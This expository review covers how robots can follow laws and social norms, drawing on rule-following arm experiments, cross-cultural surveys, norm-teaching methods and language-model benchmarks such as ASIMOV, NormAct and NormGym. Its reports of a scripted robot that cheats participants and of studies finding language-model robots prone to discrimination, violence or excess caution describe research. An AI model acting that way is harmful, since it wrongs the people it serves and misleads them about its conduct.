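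Waldner and colleagues call the mismatch between a legal conclusion and the limits on a plan the "ontological isomorphism gap". They judge legal compliance by the whole cube but task success by its midpoint, and they admit that this choice was ad hoc. They also say that they discovered how many readings were possible only when they built the grid, long after a legislator would have finished drafting. The purpose of a rule would often settle which reading is right. If the centre cell holds wet paint, no part of the cube may touch it at any time. If the cell is a weak floor panel that can bear a load for a second but not for an hour, only the cube's resting place matters. A lawmaker who states the purpose therefore helps engineers choose a reading, even without foreseeing the details.

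### Changing the law in the middle of a run

In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule at the third time step. The sign turned white, and R11 required the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre when this happened in 152 of the 400 runs. In 112 of these, a green sign had permitted the cube to be there, and the change removed that permission.

R10 got the cube out of the centre by the next time step in 114 of the 152 runs, and the cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400. The software can evidently handle a new rule without retraining the world model. But most cubes caught in the centre had entered lawfully and had no time to leave before they were in violation. Human lawmakers usually avoid this by announcing a change in advance or allowing time to comply. A city that closed a street to delivery robots without notice would need a similar exception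 for robots already on it.

### Time, records and scale

The planner spends 12.5 seconds on each push, and the slow part is the search and prediction. Applying the rules takes only 16.6 milliseconds per decision, partly because the logic's computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, as Governatori and colleagues showed. An arm at a table can wait 12.5 seconds for a plan, but a car at 10 metres per second would travel 125 metres in that time.

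The software logs every legal decision with the rule that applied and the facts behind it. The researchers could tell perception errors from reasoning errors by comparing the log with the simulator's record of where the cube really was. A physical robot has no such record, so although the log would still show what the robot took to be true, an investigator would need video or another sensor to check it.

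The simulation also removed several difficulties. The cube can't rotate. If it could, a 45-degree turn would make it 12.7 centimetres across instead of 9, and it would barely fit in a cell. The sign changes according to the cube's true position, so it never turns green by mistake. Nobody reaches onto the table, and the arm handles one object under about a dozen rules that the researchers wrote for it. The percentages depend heavily on these choices. On a grid with cells twice as wide, the same prediction errors would cause far fewer violations, so the 64.7 percent figure doesn't estimate how often a robot in a kitchen or hospital would obey the law. The causes of failure are more likely to apply to real robots, since any robot that plans from camera images makes prediction errors and needs an exact definition of each boundary.

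For future work, Waldner and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-picked safety margin with one set by conformal prediction, a statistical method. In the simplest version, an engineer records the errors of many pushes and chooses a margin large enough to cover, say, 90 percent of them. The same margin should then cover about 90 percent of new pushes, as long as they resemble the recorded ones. With the errors in this experiment, the margin would be 6.7 centimetres. But when a 9-centimetre cube passes the centre through a 13.3-centimetre cell, it has only 4.3 centimetres to spare if the whole cube must stay on the grid. The planner would find no way past that obeyed the rules, so the arm would need better predictions before it could use a margin chosen this way.

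## Asking people which norms a household robot should put first

The robot arm's researchers wrote its laws, and experts wrote the care robot's rules. In *Perceptions of domestic robots' normative behavior across cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) instead asked members of the public in China and the United States what a home robot should do when norms compete, so that a planner could use their preferences.

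### Fifteen household dilemmas

Participants read 15 short scenes and rated 39 possible robot actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each action represented one of ten norms: safety, consideration for people's feelings, privacy, data security, efficiency, social rules, the owner's commands, accommodation of other people's behaviour, honesty, and loyalty to the owner. The researchers discarded unfinished, hurried and inattentive responses, which left 301 American and 435 Chinese participants.

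They published results for six scenes. The table shows average ratings for four of them.

| Situation | What the robot does | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person walks towards it on the wrong side of a hallway | Keeps to the right (social rules) | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| | Moves aside (accommodation) | 5.61 | 4.64 |
| Someone asks what it thinks of an outfit | Answers honestly (honesty) | 5.40 | 4.69 |
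| | Answers tactfully (consideration) | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| An emergency arises while its owner is in the bathroom | Goes straight in (safety) | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knocks first (privacy) | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| It has to order groceries but doesn't know how to pay | Asks the owner (data security) | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Checks past purchases (efficiency) | 3.72 | 4.47 |

In both countries, participants wanted the robot to give way in the hallway and to ask before using payment details. The two groups ranked the norms in opposite orders for the outfit and the bathroom.

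These priorities also depend on details of the scene. Participants were more willing to let the robot barge into the bathroom for a fire than for a burst pipe. Chinese participants preferred tact when the outfit belonged to the owner's friend (5.63, against 4.20 for honesty), but honesty when it belonged to a stranger (5.61, against 4.47 for tact). A robot programmed to always put tact before honesty in China would therefore go against their preference when the outfit was a stranger's.

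### From a question to a priority order

In another scene, the participant is hosting a dinner, and the robot overhears that a guest may be allergic to an ingredient in the next dish. The robot can interrupt and tell everyone (safety), tell only the host (consideration), or do nothing because interrupting is bad manners (social rules). Li and colleagues varied who serves the dish, whether the guests are friends or family, and whether the allergy is slight or severe. Each factor had two options, which made eight versions, and each participant read one at random.

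Telling only the host got the highest rating in both countries. Americans gave 4.49 to interrupting and 1.66 to doing nothing, while Chinese participants gave 3.56 and 4.21. Sorting the actions by rating gives these priority orders:

- United States: consideration, safety, social rules
- China: consideration, social rules, safety

A robot that followed either the American or the Chinese ranking of norms would speak quietly to the host. If the host had left the room, it would warn the whole table under the American ranking and stay silent under the Chinese one.

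Chinese participants probably wouldn't want the robot to stay silent if the guest were in serious danger. Li and colleagues suggest that people in Asia treat food allergies less seriously because these allergies are less common there. If so, people in the two countries disagree about how dangerous an allergy is but may agree about how much safety matters. A robot should get the medical facts from a doctor and use a survey only to learn which norms people want it to put first.

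The top ranking in both orders is also misleading. A quiet word with the host protects the guest as well, because the host can take the dish away, so its high rating doesn't show that people put feelings before safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that matching each action to a single norm simplifies the problem.

### How different are the two countries?

The participant's country accounts for 39 percent of the variation in ratings for doing nothing about the allergy. In the other nine country comparisons, it accounts for only 1.5 to 10 percent. Ratings for knocking on the bathroom door, for example, overlap so much that a randomly chosen Chinese participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen American only about 57 percent of the time, if the ratings follow a bell curve. A robot with one setting per country would suit many homes badly, and asking each household would probably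 work better.

The Americans were also older, at about 41 on average compared with about 31 for the Chinese, and a smaller share of them were women (51 percent compared with 64 percent). Some of the apparent cultural differences may come from these differences in age and sex.

Li and colleagues conclude that Americans tend to see a robot as a machine that should obey its owner and fixed rules, such as always telling the truth. Their results fit this poorly in a scenario where an investigator wants evidence from a robot that witnessed an accident. "Always tell the truth" averaged 4.71 across both countries, but Americans rated it 3.99 when the owner was responsible and 4.70 when the owner was not. Both American figures are below the overall average, so Chinese participants must have rated truth-telling higher.

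### People who did not choose the robot

In the accident scene, the most popular option, with an average of 5.40, was for the robot to give evidence only if the owner says so. But in all six published scenes, including this one, the researchers asked participants to imagine owning the robot. Nobody answered as the person hurt in the accident or as the guest with the allergy, who might prefer an embarrassing interruption to a quiet word that the host could forget.

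People's worries about a robot depend on their place in the household. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of privacy and security concerns about social robots at home, most participants were not worried when they imagined being the main user. About half worried that a shared robot would reveal their data to their housemates.

Guests, children and cleaners often have no say in which devices a home contains. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes, calls people bystanders if devices they neither own nor really control collect data about them. It cites research showing that bystanders often don't know what the devices do, and that social and economic pressures make it hard for domestic workers in particular to object. These findings concern smart-home devices, but a robot that follows people from room to room could well make the problem worse.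 A cleaner who needs the job may put up with such a robot without approving of it, so her cooperation would be poor evidence that its norms are right.

*RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark for household robots in situations where human values conflict, requires each scenario to list everyone materially affected by the robot's decision. A survey could use such a list to ask the host, the allergic guest and the other guests separately about the dinner scene.

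### Collecting a community's norms and teaching them

Li and colleagues chose the possible actions in advance, so participants couldn't add a norm that the researchers had missed. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, start by letting people name the norms themselves. They propose four stages:

1. Collect a community's norms for each setting in which the robot will work.
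2. Put these norms into the robot's software.
3. Let members of the community judge and correct the plans that the software proposes.
4. Repeat the second and third stages in more realistic settings, and deploy the physical robot once it is reliable.

In the first stage, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant. They had 60 seconds per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or "not allowed to do here". On average, they listed 3.7 to 7.4 norms per place, with fewer prohibitions than obligations. About 77 percent named the most common obligation in a place, but agreement fell quickly for less common answers.

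People may hold a norm but not think of it within a minute, so a second study tested whether they recognise norms they are shown. For each of four places, 100 participants saw 14 actions, half from that place's list and half from other places. They accepted more than 90 percent of the place's obligations and about half of those from other places. They accepted at least 70 percent of prohibitions, even those from other places.

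Prohibitions also recur across places more often than obligations. Of the 80 leading obligations, 70 appeared in only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 leading prohibitions. This is a problem for the modular planner by Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, which saves computing time only if few norms apply together, because a prohibition that holds in many rooms can apply alongside each room's own norms.

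Malle and colleagues would give each norm a strength from −1 for the strictest prohibition to +1 for the strictest obligation. The robot receives a penalty for breaking a norm but no reward for keeping one, because otherwise it could collect endless rewards for prohibitions it isn't breaking. Efficiency is also treated as a norm, perhaps with a strength of 0.3. If announcing itself before entering a patient's room has a strength of 0.8, the robot will spend a few seconds doing so. Because the task and the norms are on the same scale, a long enough delay could still outweigh a courtesy, as with other penalties.

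In the third stage, people play a "norm learning game" with the software. They might tell a nurse-assistant robot that it is at the front desk and has to take medication to Ms. Jones. The robot proposes a plan, and the players correct it if the robot has misjudged where it is, left out a norm (such as asking the chief physician before collecting pain medication), or given a norm the wrong strength. Because the game takes place in text or virtual reality, the robot can safely propose something forbidden and learn that it is forbidden, which it could hardly do by watching people who follow the rules.

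Malle and colleagues carried out only the two studies for the first stage and some work on words for the strength of a norm. The game and the robot were still plans, and "a full test of this model is yet to come". Their results show that people in a community agree on many norms, but not that a robot taught this way would behave well.

### What happens when a robot breaks a norm

Saying what a robot should do is different from judging what it did. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, point out that blame also depends on an agent's reasons and on whether it could have prevented the violation. They gave people in Japan and the United States a story in which a repair robot or a human can divert a runaway mine train, killing one miner to save four. Participants in the two countries applied somewhat different norms, but both groups blamed the robot more than the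 human for failing to act.

These judgements were about a story. Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants' Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour*, studied 62 people who met a robot in person. Each took turns with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, to find objects hidden in a laboratory, and believed that every object they found was worth $2. For half the participants, Fetch behaved well. For the other half, it broke four norms:

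- It rammed boxes marked "Fragile" to reach an object.
- It kept searching during the participant's turn.
- It made a loud noise, although the participant had heard that researchers nearby needed quiet.
- It took a cup from the participant's bin and counted it as its own.

*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023), a thesis on the same experiment, reports the questionnaire results. The last column shows how likely a difference at least this large would be if Fetch's behaviour had no effect.

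| Measure (possible scores) | Fetch behaved well | Fetch broke norms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.183 |

The result for discomfort is the most convincing. The p-values for trust and enjoyment are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and one such result can easily arise by chance when researchers test several measures at once. The 2025 article reports that participants also rated the norm-breaking Fetch as less competent, but the thesis found no clear difference. Participants whose Fetch broke norms also talked more and showed more emotion, and sensors on their hands recorded signs of greater stress.

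How severe people judged a violation to be did not always match how much it bothered them. On average, participants rated the noise and the theft as clearly severe. But their average ratings of how bothered they were exceeded the middle of the scale only for the theft and the stolen time, the two violations in which they themselves lost something.

The design makes it hard to isolate the effect of breaking norms. Fetch often won by one object when it cheated, but when it behaved well, it found at most three of the five objects and the participant usually won. Participants may have enjoyed playing against the cheating robot less partly because they lost. The comparison of competence is tilted in the cheating robot's favor, because the well-behaved robot visibly failed to find things.

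A robot's manner can also change how people react to its mistakes. *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*, on the Criminal Law Library Blog, describes a 2026 experiment by Yigit Topoglu and colleagues in which people interacted with the humanoid robot Pepper. The robot interrupted them, made irrelevant comments and defended opinions with bad logic. According to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, a measure of Pepper's influence on them fell from 0.25 to 0.10 after such errors, and their reported trust also fell.

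Pepper nodded, gestured and made eye contact for half the participants and stayed still for the rest. News Arena India reported that two brain regions began to work more closely together only with the expressive robot, and that this change predicted a rise in the hormone oxytocin and, through it, a loss of trust. Writing on Robohub, the researchers interpret this as a shift from seeing a malfunction to seeing a social offence. Making a robot more lifelike may therefore also raise the standard of manners that people expect from it.

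### What people say and what they accept

In the Pepper experiment, reported trust and the robot's influence fell together, but lower reported trust doesn't always change how people treat a robot. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) cites a study in which a robot's failures lowered the trust that participants reported without changing how they spoke to it.

Watching a violation also differs from suffering one. Lawrence describes an experiment by Korman and colleagues in which people who watched videos of a robot littering or cutting in line tended to dismiss the behavior as unintentional or implausible. Someone who has just lost $2 to a robot is less likely to dismiss it. The ratings from China and the United States are even less direct, since those participants only imagined the robot.

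Even the experiments with real robots were short laboratory visits, so they don't show what a family would tolerate after six months. Researchers could test this better by asking people to rate the options, giving them a robot that follows their ratings, and counting how often they overrule it or switch it off. They would also have to question the rest of the household in private, because those people may not feel free to overrule the robot or switch it off.

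### When a community's norms are wrong

Even a robot that follows its community's norms perfectly can behave badly, because communities have upheld some terrible norms, including racial segregation.

Choosing whose norms count can cause trouble. A receptionist robot that asks all visitors to uncover their faces may follow office custom in much of western Europe, but it would offend women who wear a niqab. If 51 of 100 residents favour a norm and the robot adopts it, the other 49 have to live with conduct they reject. Leaving the choice to a small panel doesn't solve this, because the panel may impose its own idea of what is good for others. For example, a robot that ignores any request containing a swear word enforces manners that an adult user never agreed to.

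People can also unintentionally mislead researchers about what they want. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students disliked heavy drinking but went along with it because they thought everyone else approved. Malle and colleagues risk this problem when they ask what one is "supposed" to do, because the answer reflects what people think others expect. Li and colleagues instead asked for each participant's own opinion. Researchers who asked both questions could find norms that persist only because nobody admits to disliking them.

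A robot that learns by watching people has a different problem, because their habits may conflict with their beliefs. Staff may sincerely believe in treating male and female managers equally and still listen less carefully to the women. The robot would learn to do the same, without learning that the staff believe in equal treatment.

Norms also change, sometimes within weeks, as when handshakes became a health risk in early 2020. When someone breaks a norm, a robot can't easily tell ordinary rudeness from the start of a new custom. A robot that keeps following an old norm may slow the change by making the norm look more popular than it is. Robots can also create new habits, for instance if people who bark orders at a machine all day begin to speak to one another the same way.

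Supporters of norm-following reply that a robot in a home inevitably takes part in social life. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* argues that robots entering daily life must be adapted to social interaction and human culture. This is partly persuasive, since a robot without norms would still interrupt people and walk in on them. Its designers would have to choose its manners, and they have biases too, which nobody would have surveyed.

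Malle and colleagues expect their learning game to help communities notice contradictions and biases in their norms, because the robot can point out inconsistent feedback and ask about it. Regular updates would also correct many outdated norms. But neither measure helps much against a prejudice that a community holds consistently, and a robot that learns quickly from its neighbours would soon pick it up.

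It seems better to treat surveys as evidence about manners and to set rules that no majority can remove, perhaps for safety and equal treatment. Within those rules, the household could decide matters that affect only its members, such as whether the robot knocks, and guests would have a say in matters that affect them.

### Should the law require good manners?

In the chapter *Robots in a Civilized Society* (2024), Omri Rachum-Twaig and Ohad Somech examine whether, and how far, the law should require robots to follow social norms. They classify human-robot interactions by their relation to social norms and consider how large numbers of robots may change existing norms in different settings.

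People rarely need a law to make them polite, because embarrassment and disapproval are usually enough. A robot feels no embarrassment, but its maker will lose money if enough owners return it. This gives owners some power over how the robot behaves, while a guest or a cleaner has almost none. That difference is the best argument for a legal duty to follow norms, and it applies mainly to norms that protect people other than the owner.

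The case for legislating manners in general is weaker. A court would need to know which community's norm applies, and even participants within one country disagreed about whether a robot should knock in an emergency. A law could also keep a norm in force after people have abandoned it. A broad duty to behave "reasonably" would be more flexible, but engineers would again have to turn a vague word into software. A more modest law could require makers to disclose which norms their robots put first, in terms that both buyers and visitors could understand.

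## Using language models to judge social norms

A survey covers only the norms that researchers ask about or that people think of in the time allowed, and a household robot will encounter many more. Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including etiquette advice, novels and complaints about neighbours, so they have picked up many norms that nobody has listed. A designer can therefore ask a model about a situation instead of writing a rule for it. But models can still miss some norms. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, point out that people rarely write down some prohibitions, such as not using a stranger's toothbrush.

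A robot can use a language model to judge a scene, such as whether someone has jumped a queue. It can also use one to interpret an instruction, such as a request for "a mug" when there are three on the counter. The most ambitious use is to let the model choose the robot's next action, which separate software must approve before the robot moves.

### Judging a scene

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models that can read text and images by asking them questions about 30 short stories and 30 comic strips of the same stories. Each story was about one of five norms: knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a line, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. In some versions, a character followed the norm, with or without praise. In others, the character broke it, and a bystander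 did nothing, gave gentle advice or scolded them. In the hardest version, someone also scolded the people who had let the violation pass.

The models answered eight questions about each story, such as what the norm was and whether anyone broke it. On average, they got 95.3 percent right for the text and 83.6 percent for the comics. Median accuracy fell to 75 percent in the hardest version. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 237 of 240 right for the text and 222 for the comics. Two of the researchers set the correct answers, and two outsiders, who each checked the stories for one norm, agreed with at least 95.8 percent of them. GPT-4o therefore came fairly close to a human reader, even on the comics.

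But the test was easier than it looks from the scores. Six of the eight questions are yes-or-no, and across the six versions of a story the right answer to these is "no" 25 times out of 36, so a program that always answered "no" would get 69 percent of them right. The wording of the questions also reveals that the story contains a norm, and the stories contain little else. A robot in a busy kitchen sees many things unrelated to any norm, and it has to notice when a norm applies without being asked.

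### Which mug?

Suppose someone in a shared kitchen asks a robot for a mug, and there is one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. Someone about to serve drinks wants the clean one, while someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 scenes like this and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected won or tied the vote, and used these to generate 9,000 variations for the models.

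GPT-4.1 picked the expected object 57 percent of the time when given only a description of the scene. Nine of the other 11 models scored between 40 and 55 percent. When the researchers added a list of the norms in the test and a formal description of the scene, GPT-4.1 scored 99.6 percent. The formal description made little difference by itself, so the improvement came from the list. The model could evidently apply a norm it was given, but often failed to work out which norm mattered. However, the list made the task much easier than it would be in a home, because the researchers had built every scene from one of the listed norms.

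The 57 percent also looks less bad next to the human answers. Across the 51 scenes, people picked only the expected object in half of their 460 responses, picked it along with something else in another third, and left it out in the remaining 16 percent. When people disagree this much about what a speaker meant, it is often sensible to ask the speaker, but the test didn't allow the models to do this. A better test for a household robot would check whether it asks when it should.

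### Written constitutions

A designer who doesn't want to rely on the norms a model has absorbed can give it rules written in ordinary language. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call a list of such rules a constitution. The software places it at the start of the model's instructions. The researchers wanted rules for everyday dangers that are hard to list in full, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

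They generated the rules and the test questions together:

1. They took a photograph of an ordinary home or office and had a model suggest a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a chainsaw to a table.
2. An image generator made the change.
3. The model wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot, but not for a butler clearing the dining table.
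4. The model also wrote rules that would prevent the bad actions, and the researchers assembled constitutions from these rules.

The ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can recognise undesirable instructions. Some of its questions came from hospital injury reports. People labelled some of the instructions for comparison.

In one example, a robot cook is told to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged that this violated the constitution (a set of rules), cited the rule about fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first. With the best constitution, a model's judgements matched people's 84.3 percent of the time, more often than with no constitution or one written by humans. Automatically revising the rules raised the score of one generated constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

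Even in the best result, about one judgement in six is wrong. The error rate should be lower in an ordinary home, because the benchmark concentrates on situations where something could go wrong. One advantage of a constitution is that a hospital or a family can read and change it, and Sermanet and colleagues argue that different places need different rules. But a language model still has to interpret the rules each time, and nobody can prove that it will do so correctly. Sermanet and colleagues also found a trade-off between short, general constitutions, which rely more on the model's own good judgement, and long, detailed ones, which hold up better if someone has tampered with the model.

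A model can also absorb prejudice from its training text. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) cites an earlier study in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. The paper proposes tests for direct discrimination in tasks such as choosing how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show, and how to help in a rescue or at home. It also assesses safety, because language models have produced text inciting violence, harassment and theft. It calls for routine and comprehensive risk assessments, since companies already demonstrate robots that use language models among people.

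Checking one action at a time would miss much of this discrimination. Suppose a care robot stands one metre from most residents but two metres from residents of one ethnic group. Either distance is polite, so both would satisfy a rule about distance. The discrimination is apparent only from comparing how the robot treats different people in the same situation.

### Noticing a norm during a task

The models that answered questions about stories classified jumping a queue as wrong. *NormAct* tests whether a model follows such norms when nobody mentions them. The model receives a simulated scene from the robot's point of view and an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road, and writes a plan. Like the stories, the 550 scenes include queues and elderly people. In every scene, the model can reach its goal by either following or breaking the norm.

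Without a hint, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4 percent of their combined trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 percent. These models are newer than the ones that scored 95 percent on the stories, so high scores on questions are poor evidence that a robot will behave well. The two tests also differ in other ways, and a precise comparison would require running the same models on both.

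A broad hint, such as "traffic rules", improved compliance, and stating the specific rule improved it further. With Gemini 3 Pro, describing the relevant objects and people in words, without mentioning any norm, worked better than supplying five general norms from a collection of 150,000. The model's main difficulty therefore seems to be recognising which parts of the scene matter, and a longer list of norms would probably not fix that.

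Reminding the robot before each task isn't a full solution either, because someone who knew which norm applied wrote the hint for each scene, and no one would do this for a robot in a home. The researchers trained a separate model, NormPredictor, to produce the hint from the image and the goal. This also improved compliance, so a robot might do better with one model that looks for norms and another that plans the task.

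In *NormAct*, the model plans from what it sees at the start, so the test doesn't cover norms that become active partway through a task, as when a child runs into the kitchen while the robot is carrying a hot pan.

### Learning an unfamiliar norm

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can learn unwritten local norms, such as a rule a new carer soon picks up that nobody changes the television channel during a certain programme. It uses 50 arbitrary norms invented for the test, so that a model couldn't have learned them from text. One norm requires everyone to leave by the left door, another allows people to move only on even-numbered turns, and several require queues in odd shapes.

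The model controls a newcomer in a simple grid that represents a place such as a café. Six to ten figures move around the grid, and any figure that breaks a hidden norm gets a red X for one turn. The newcomer has 200 turns to pursue its own goals and work out the norm. It then faces new situations, in which the shortest route to its goals always breaks the norm. The table shows the results in the same room layout.

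| Newcomer | Goals reached | Both goals reached with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 88.0% |

The models mostly follow a norm once they know it, as they did with the mugs. Claude Opus 5's score fell only slightly, to 51.3 percent, in a room it hadn't seen before, so what it learned wasn't tied to one layout.

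The human figure in the table includes only the best attempt at each norm, so it doesn't show that people are better at this. Fifty people each played under two of the 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. If every attempt had a 41 percent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). An average person could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5.

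People and models seemed to learn in different ways. The models' guesses about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another figure get a red X, and hardly at all after seeing others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that it must not move near figures from another group. Over the next 56 turns, it saw others make 173 such moves without a penalty, any of which should have raised doubts. It revised this conclusion only after receiving a penalty itself. Human players reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on that and on their own mistakes.

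A care robot that learned like this would have to offend someone to learn each rule. It might not learn even then, because people rarely give a signal as clear as a red X. Pelikan and colleagues found that people on the street often just adjust to a delivery robot without reacting to it, and a robot could easily mistake this for approval.

Training a small model to choose permitted moves and judge other figures' moves helped a little. The model had never succeeded before training, but its success rate on new norms then reached 13.7 percent. It still learned almost nothing from watching others. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained only this one small model, so a larger one might benefit more.

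### A model that proposes and software that checks

SANDRA, the driving system by Lin and colleagues, has a language model rank a few driving actions and then carries out the first one that passes a formal check. It therefore doesn't depend on the model's choice being right.

In one test, a car approaches traffic lights in a German town at 7.7 metres per second, and its passenger has asked it to "drive faster". GPT-4o suggests three actions, and the software checks whether the car could carry out each one for the next 2.5 seconds without ending up where another vehicle is likely to be.

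| Suggestion, best first | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Accelerate and move to the right lane | Unsafe: no free position left after 2.4 seconds |
| Keep the same speed and move to the right lane | Unsafe: leads to a collision |
| Slow down and stay in the lane | Safe, but breaks a traffic rule |

The third action fails because of a norm conflict. The car is going too fast to brake gently and still keep a safe distance if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. It could keep the distance by braking hard, but German law forbids abrupt braking without a reason. The car therefore follows its emergency plan and brakes to a standstill. Nobody is hurt, though the passenger had wanted to go faster. The encoded rules resolve the conflict by counting the emergency plan as a good reason for hard braking.

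The table compares SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system that uses a language model without a formal check, in dense traffic on a simulated four-lane highway, with 30 runs of six seconds each. In this test, SANDRA's safety check allows for any movement the other cars might make, not only the most likely one.

| System | Runs without a collision | Time without a collision or violation | Distance travelled | Time in emergency braking |
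|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 27% | 94.8 m | – |
| SANDRA, safety check only | 100% | 47% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SANDRA, safety check and traffic rules | 100% | 70% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

The check prevented every collision. Adding a check of the traffic rules made the car follow them more closely, but it travelled 21 percent less distance and spent over a quarter of the time in emergency braking. This was partly because most test runs began with the car already too close to the one ahead. Passengers would be unlikely to accept so much hard braking on a real trip.

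The language model contributed little to safety. Including the traffic rules in its instructions made its first suggestion only slightly more likely to be safe, and the software could check all 12 possible combinations of actions in less time than the model took to answer. The model is useful mainly for choosing among safe actions, for example to suit how the passenger likes to travel. This division of labour seems sensible because a bad choice among safe actions does little harm.

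The same design is harder to use for social norms, because nobody has expressed tact, or the television rule in a care home, as a formula. Designers could write such rules by hand, as with the care robot, but using a language model was supposed to save them that work. If they use a second language model as the checker, they lose the guarantee. A practical compromise would be to check dangerous actions formally and rely on the language model for manners.

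### Answering in time

GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to suggest its three actions, and the car in the example would travel 43 metres in that time. A much smaller model running on a local computer took 0.67 seconds, during which the car would travel about 5 metres. The safety check took 0.03 seconds.

Speed matters even more when two people negotiate who goes first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, using a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian, the other controls a car, and both want to cross the same point. Players lose points for changing speed, gain 50 for crossing first, and lose far more if they collide. The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between people.

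Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers showed them 6,924 moments from the recordings and asked what each would do next. Three of the five models were more likely than people to cause a collision and no more likely to cross first. A fourth crossed first more often but also took more risks, and the fifth was too cautious. Telling the models to put safety first made them too cautious as well.

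Yang and colleagues compared good and bad rounds between people and found three principles of smooth crossings. The players make it clear early who will go first, one goes while the other yields, and the one with the better position or speed usually gets priority. The models did better when their instructions included these principles. The researchers then trained small, fast programs to reproduce the improved behaviour, and these could play against people in real time. The programs scored nearly four times as many points as the baseline strategy and 43 percent more than two people playing each other.

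This suggests that designers could avoid the delay by having a large model work out good behaviour in advance and a small program carry it out. They would need to know beforehand which kind of encounter the robot will face, so the approach suits road crossings better than homes, where encounters are harder to predict. The players also risked only points, and a pedestrian facing a real car may be much less willing to go first.
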